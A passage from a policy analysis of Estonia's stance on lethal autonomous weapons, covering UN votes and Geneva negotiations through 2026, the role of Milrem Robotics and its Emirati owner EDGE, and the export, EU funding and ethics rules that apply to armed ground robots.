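The first resolution, 78/241, put LAWS on the UN General Assembly's agenda for 2024. States adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). They adopted the second, 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024).

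Estonia abstained in December 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) names the other abstainers as China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and Ukraine. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Finland neither abstained nor voted against.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, the four newcomers among the ten sponsors of the 2024 draft articles, abstained. None of the original six sponsors abstained or voted against, and Australia voted in favour, so a state could believe that IHL is sufficient and still support the resolution. Romania and Ukraine also abstained and, like the four newcomers, are on or near Russia's western border.

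Creutz suggests that the Baltic states, Poland and Romania probably abstained to keep all options open in responding to Russia, but cites no Estonian explanation of vote. A wish to protect the GGE is a less convincing motive, because the resolutions mostly referred the subject back to the GGE, as Creutz notes, and Finland shared Estonia's attachment to that forum but did not abstain.

Estonia's votes in other years are less clear. Creutz writes that the Baltic states abstained in the First Committee, where the Assembly votes on disarmament drafts before the final vote, but does not say in which years. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that states adopted a third resolution, 80/57, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. At least eight of the fifteen states that had abstained a year earlier therefore did not abstain again, and Estonia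 may have been one of them. A vote in favour would not have been a major concession. Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty, was disappointed that the resolution did not call for negotiations and described it as "a modest approach".

### The last GGE sessions and the Review Conference

The GGE held its last two sessions under the 2023 mandate in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the chair, In den Bosch, expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. He circulated a revised rolling text in June, put it into a draft final report in July and offered further compromises in August. When the last session opened, delegates had 30 hours of meeting time left. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), he asked them that day for "nothing less, but also nothing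 more" than a set of elements of an instrument.

The report they adopted kept a characterisation of LAWS and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed this but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. It counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including a majority (70) of the CCW's 128 parties. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Estonia did not block the report, which passed by consensus, but this shows only that it could accept the text.

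The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the negotiations that followed. Løvold favours binding rules and is clearly angry about the outcome, but covers the successive drafts in detail. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of that proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. Another draft sentence would have had the new text mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

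On Friday afternoon delegates considered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then made concessions in stages, accepting first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then one with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

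The sentence about clarifying and codifying the law resembles the purpose that the sponsors of the draft articles gave in Article 7, but this resemblance is not evidence that Estonia proposed or supported the sentence in November. Løvold attributes the weakening of the text to Russia and the United States and does not mention Estonia, and the decisive bargaining took place in private. Creutz's description of Estonia as opposed to a treaty dates from May, so it cannot show what Estonian diplomats said six months later.

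The decision still allows the result Estonia prefers. An "instrument" could be a binding protocol, but it could also be a non-binding text much like the draft articles.

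## What industry had to do with it, and the rules Milrem works under

An open-ended "instrument" suits both a government that wants to protect its robot makers and one that believes existing law is enough, so the outcome in Geneva cannot show which motive mattered. Idarand's 2023 study comes closest to stating an industrial motive, but Idarand had left the foreign ministry more than two years before publishing it.

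### Idarand's case for protecting industry

Idarand writes that many Estonian companies work on ground robots, loitering munitions and drone swarms. International rules on such weapons would therefore affect Estonia's defence innovation and its chances of cooperating with other countries. A web summary of the study says more bluntly that public perceptions and regulation together "could cripple Estonia's defence industry".

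This is a little puzzling, because Idarand also says that no Estonian company working on military robots was developing LAWS at the time, so a ban should not cripple anyone there. Idarand worries mostly about stigma. Public hostility can influence financing and discourage companies from defence work, and Idarand recalls that Google's staff forced it to withdraw from a defence contract in 2018. A company that makes remotely operated robots might suffer because voters and officials do not distinguish them from "killer robots". That could happen, but Idarand names no Estonian company that has lost a grant or contract this way.

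The study is weaker evidence of what the government was thinking, because it carries a disclaimer that the views are the author's own and appeared almost five years after Estonia's first statements. The government reasons that Idarand reports are legal and technical. Estonia relied on IHL, and argued in 2018 that a pre-emptive ban is hard to draft because autonomy is more complex than the weapons states have regulated before. Estonian experts who develop AI and military robots also favoured a softer approach than a treaty. They may have persuaded the diplomats, or the two groups may have reached the same view separately.

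Official texts such as the 2025 defence AI strategy show an interest in the industry's success, but that strategy came seven years after the first statements in Geneva. Milrem also has good connections. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's defence firm EDGE acquires majority stake in Estonia's Milrem Robotics* names Riho Terras, a former commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, as chairman of Milrem's supervisory board. His career presumably gives him access to ministers, but that is not evidence that he ever discussed the Geneva talks with them.

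Estonian World's *Estonian defence firms sought a €700 million drone shield deal* (November 2026) reported that companies had sought a contract for a nationwide drone defence system without a public tender. The proposal raised questions about political connections, but it concerned a purchase, not a treaty.

### What the other countries' choices suggest

Milrem does not seem to explain Estonia's position, because Latvia and Lithuania backed the same draft articles and abstained with Estonia in the General Assembly, and neither appears to have a comparable company. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), written for the peace organisation PAX, examined 50 arms producers chosen for their military sales or the relevance of their products. The list includes Milrem and Poland's WB Group, which makes loitering munitions, but no Latvian or Lithuanian company.

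Having an arms industry also doesn't make a government oppose negotiations. Thales, Rheinmetall, Leonardo, Kongsberg and Saab are also on Slijper's list, and their home countries (France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Sweden) all supported negotiations in 2025. In 2019 the German industry association BDI asked its government to press for a binding ban on weapons that let a machine make the final decision to use force against people. A company that does not intend to build such weapons might welcome a treaty that restrains its competitors. Milrem told PAX that it developed autonomy only for its vehicles' mobility, so it could have taken the same position as BDI.

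Estonia's alliance with the United States is a plausible alternative explanation. The United States was an original sponsor of the draft articles, and Estonia depends heavily on it for defence. According to Idarand, the joint statement that Finland signed in December 2021 accused some states of abusing the consensus rule and pointed at the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Britain leads the NATO battlegroup in Estonia, so Estonia would have publicly rebuked two of its most important protectors by signing. Finland was not yet a NATO member, but it kept the same position after joining in 2023, so the alliance explains the 2021 split better than the later one.

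Fear of Russia is harder to separate from industrial interest. In August 2026 a fire broke out at Milrem's plant in Tallinn, and on 29 September the Estonian authorities called it arson ordered by Russian intelligence services, which Russia denies. A company director said in RBC-Ukraine's *Що відбувається після підпалу на замовлення РФ* (2026) that Milrem still planned to deliver more than 150 vehicles to Ukraine by the end of the year. For a country in Estonia's situation, protecting an arms maker is a form of security policy. However, the fire came too late to explain the positions Estonia took in 2018.

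Finland supported negotiations even though it borders Russia, had shared Estonia's argument in 2018 and had companies in iMUGS. Finland has no company quite like Milrem, which fits the industrial explanation, but neither do Latvia and Lithuania, which took Estonia's side. Estonia most likely moved with neighbours that rely on the United States, and its industry gave it no reason to do otherwise. This is an inference from only a few countries. The grants, the army trials and Idarand's argument are all documented, but none of them shows that a company changed what Estonia said in Geneva. Estonia's 2021 proposal to cover software that only finds targets is some evidence against company influence, because it would have brought more products under scrutiny.

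### What Estonians told the Military Academy

Public opinion could also be an influence. The Estonian Military Academy surveyed it in a study dated January 2022, and Idarand reports that 89 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable to leave life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons, while 85 per cent did not trust machines to tell civilians from combatants. But 60 per cent accepted the development of armed UGVs under strict rules, and only 20 per cent wanted to ban them.

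These answers are compatible, since a person can remotely control an armed UGV's weapon. The 20 per cent figure does not measure support for a LAWS treaty, because respondents were apparently answering about armed ground robots in general. Many who accepted a remotely operated robot might still want to ban one that chooses its own targets. Most respondents (77 per cent) also doubted that governments could agree on the issue.

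The polling data are not public, and Idarand gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022), Research in Estonia's popular account of the research, gives no sample size either. The exact questions matter because, as Idarand points out, people are likely to answer differently about "killer robots" than about autonomous weapons that protect friendly troops.

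Wagner's *Initial Overview of the Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (IMUGS) Project* explains that the Academy did the research as a partner in the Milrem-led iMUGS project, so it had an interest in the results. But the 89 per cent figure hardly helps the case for autonomous weapons, and one of the Academy's researchers, Janar Pekarev, told Research in Estonia that weapons which select and engage targets without human intervention pose a serious challenge to IHL.

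The survey came too late to shape Estonia's position of 2018 and 2019, but it suggests that Estonians want more human control than their government asked for in Geneva. Most civilians in the wider research would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a person controlled them at all times, whereas Estonia's 2019 argument allows that control to vary with the weapon and its surroundings. Politicians have had little reason to address this difference because, according to Idarand, weapon autonomy has never been a prominent issue in Estonian politics.

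### EDGE's purchase and investment screening

EDGE, a defence conglomerate backed by Abu Dhabi, has held a majority stake in Milrem since February 2023. EDGE Group's *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics* calls the deal the largest foreign investment in Estonia's defence industry, though the companies did not disclose the price. According to Zawya, the remaining shareholders included the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, Milrem chief executive Kuldar Väärsi and Estonian private investors, some of them employees.

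Estonia could not screen the purchase. The government heard about it only days before the announcement, and its new foreign investment law did not take effect until September 2023 (Sprenger, 2023, *EU scrutinizes Emirati takeover of Estonian robotics firm*). Under that law, the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority handles applications from non-EU investors who want a significant stake in sensitive companies, including arms makers. If EDGE sold Milrem to another non-EU buyer today, that buyer would probably need permission.

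EDGE's interests may differ from Estonia's. Gosselin-Malo pointed out in 2024 that production in Ukraine could be awkward for EDGE because Abu Dhabi considers itself neutral in the war. So far, that neutrality has not stopped Milrem from supplying Ukraine in large numbers.

### Export licences and weapons reviews

Milrem is still subject to Estonian export control under EDGE's ownership. The Strategic Goods Act requires it to have a licence to export military equipment or to send controlled designs or software to its owner in Abu Dhabi. The Strategic Goods Commission, an interagency body at the foreign ministry, decides on applications, and customs officers enforce its decisions at the border. The foreign ministry, which also represents Estonia in Geneva, therefore has a leading role in deciding where Milrem can sell.

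The EU's common rules on arms exports set minimum criteria. Member states must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment to commit serious violations of IHL, and they must consider whether the equipment might reach someone else. These criteria concern the buyer and the likely use, and do not prohibit a weapon merely because it is autonomous.

The export rules also depend on where Milrem builds a vehicle. Sprenger reported in June 2026 that the plant in Born had produced its first THeMIS for the Dutch government. Exports from Born need Dutch approval, although Estonia still controls the military technology that Milrem transfers from Tallinn.

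Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, Estonia must review weapons for its own forces, and a buyer such as Ukraine or the Netherlands must do its own review. A cargo THeMIS may not count as a weapon, but the duty clearly applies once the vehicle carries a machine gun. The United Arab Emirates is also a party to the protocol, so it would have to review an armed THeMIS for its own forces.

No international body checks these reviews, and states do not have to publish them. Idarand notes that the reviews may require more money and technical skill than some countries have. A small army could be tempted to rely on the manufacturer's test results, since the manufacturer knows the software best. The army may use them, but it still has to reach its own legal conclusion.

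### EU money and the AI Act

The European Defence Fund normally excludes companies controlled by a non-EU country. Sprenger reported that such a company can take part only if it convinces Brussels that it will not endanger European security interests or pass what it learns to its owners. The Fund's 2021 regulation also requires the company's home government, Estonia's in Milrem's case, to approve these guarantees.

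After EDGE's purchase, the European Commission began assessing whether Milrem remained eligible, and Milrem promised safeguards. Such a takeover of a consortium's leader mid-project appeared to be unprecedented. The Commission can withhold future funding from a company whose guarantees are inadequate, or exclude it. The Fund later chose Milrem to coordinate iMUGS2, so the Commission presumably accepted its guarantees.

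The same regulation, as Idarand quotes it, bars the Fund from supporting LAWS that attack people unless there is a "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they choose and strike. The regulation does not specify how much control is meaningful, and the word "possibility" may allow a weapon that normally acts alone if an operator can intervene. Kulueva and Bidas (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive Regulation*, also criticise the EU for defining LAWS inadequately. The Commission applies the rule when it screens proposals, but the rule covers only the Fund's money, so a company can still use its own or its owner's money to develop a weapon that the rule excludes.

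The EU's AI Act adds very little to the rules Milrem works under. When the act was still a draft, Idarand worried that it might come to restrict military research, partly because projects under the Fund must comply with EU law. The version adopted in 2024 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than on who makes it, so the act could apply if Milrem sold its navigation software in a firefighting vehicle. National market surveillance authorities would then enforce it.

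### Milrem's ethics policy and the PAX rating

Milrem Robotics' own *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions* also bars the company from developing anything that can fire a weapon "without Meaningful Human Control". Milrem says it requires its staff, clients and partners to commit to this principle. Their commitment matters because other companies supply the guns and missiles. By 2019 manufacturers had fitted the THeMIS or versions of it with machine guns and Javelin anti-tank missiles, and MBDA planned to add Brimstone missiles, according to Slijper.

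As written, Milrem's policy is stricter than Estonia's legal position. Estonia asks whether people can use a weapon lawfully and treats human control as a means to that end. Milrem requires human control for its own sake, and does so at the development stage. Its policy is also broader than the European Defence Fund's rule, because it covers weapons that fire at objects as well as at people. But the policy does not define meaningful human control, so much of the difference from Estonia's position would disappear if Milrem adopted Estonia's view that designers, testers, commanders and operators can exercise the necessary control between them.

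The policy does not name an outside body to enforce it or set a penalty for breaking it. A customer who broke the commitment might lose Milrem's support, if the contract allowed that, but the policy does not explain how the company would find out about the breach. EDGE, as majority owner, could probably have the policy changed.

Idarand says the policy helped Milrem get a "highly responsible" rank from PAX. In the PAX report, Slijper placed Milrem among four companies showing "best practice", but the phrase "highly responsible" does not appear. To qualify, a company had to answer the survey and explain how it kept people in control. Only eleven of the 50 companies responded, and eight of those answered the questions.

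PAX therefore rewarded clear answers. It inspected no software, and Slijper declined to draw conclusions about how much human control the products had. Milrem's answer was unusually concrete. A spokesperson said that the vehicle could drive between waypoints and avoid obstacles, but that it was "simply not possible to autonomously target". At the time, two soldiers operated the THeMIS by remote control from no more than 100 metres away. The rating is seven years old and predates EDGE's purchase, so it is weak evidence of what the company is developing in 2026.

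### Three versions of one robot

A THeMIS that drives itself along a forest track is not a LAWS if a soldier watches its camera feed, picks the target and fires the gun, because the soldier performs both critical functions. Milrem's policy and the European Defence Fund's rule both allow this arrangement. The robot still needs an export licence if it leaves Estonia, and the army that acquires it has to review it. That review should consider the remote link, because a delayed picture could lead the soldier to fire at someone who has just moved into the line of fire. The AI Act does not apply if the vehicle and its software are exclusively military.

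Another version might shoot down drones automatically. An officer would switch it on for one hour and limit it to one part of the sky, and the software would choose which drones to engage. It could count as a LAWS under the GGE's December 2025 draft even though it would attack only equipment. Under Estonia's legal argument, it would probably be acceptable over a trench line but much harder to justify over a town, because the software might mistake a civilian drone for a military one and stray bullets would fall among houses. The Fund could pay for it, since the Fund's rule concerns strikes against humans.

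This version is the hardest test of Milrem's policy because the gun fires without anyone approving the target, which the policy seems to forbid. Milrem could reply that the officer's limits and an off switch amount to meaningful control, but that would be hard to reconcile with its 2019 statement that it developed autonomy only for mobility. On a strict reading, the policy rules out a product that Estonian law and EU funding rules would probably allow. Milrem may be tempted to make it, given that Estonian companies were seeking €700 million for drone defence in 2026.

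If the software also fires at people, the rules differ more. Milrem's policy forbids developing this version unless a person has meaningful control, and the Fund cannot pay for it if such control is impossible. Estonia's legal position has no such absolute rule and depends instead on whether an operator could use the robot lawfully. In practice, an operator usually could not, because the software would have to recognise civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. An Article 36 review might therefore reject this version, or permit it only in a closed area under strict limits.

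The Estonian government could refuse an export licence if it saw a clear risk of serious violations. But if EDGE paid for the development and Milrem dropped its policy, none of the rules described here would automatically stop engineers in Tallinn from building a prototype.
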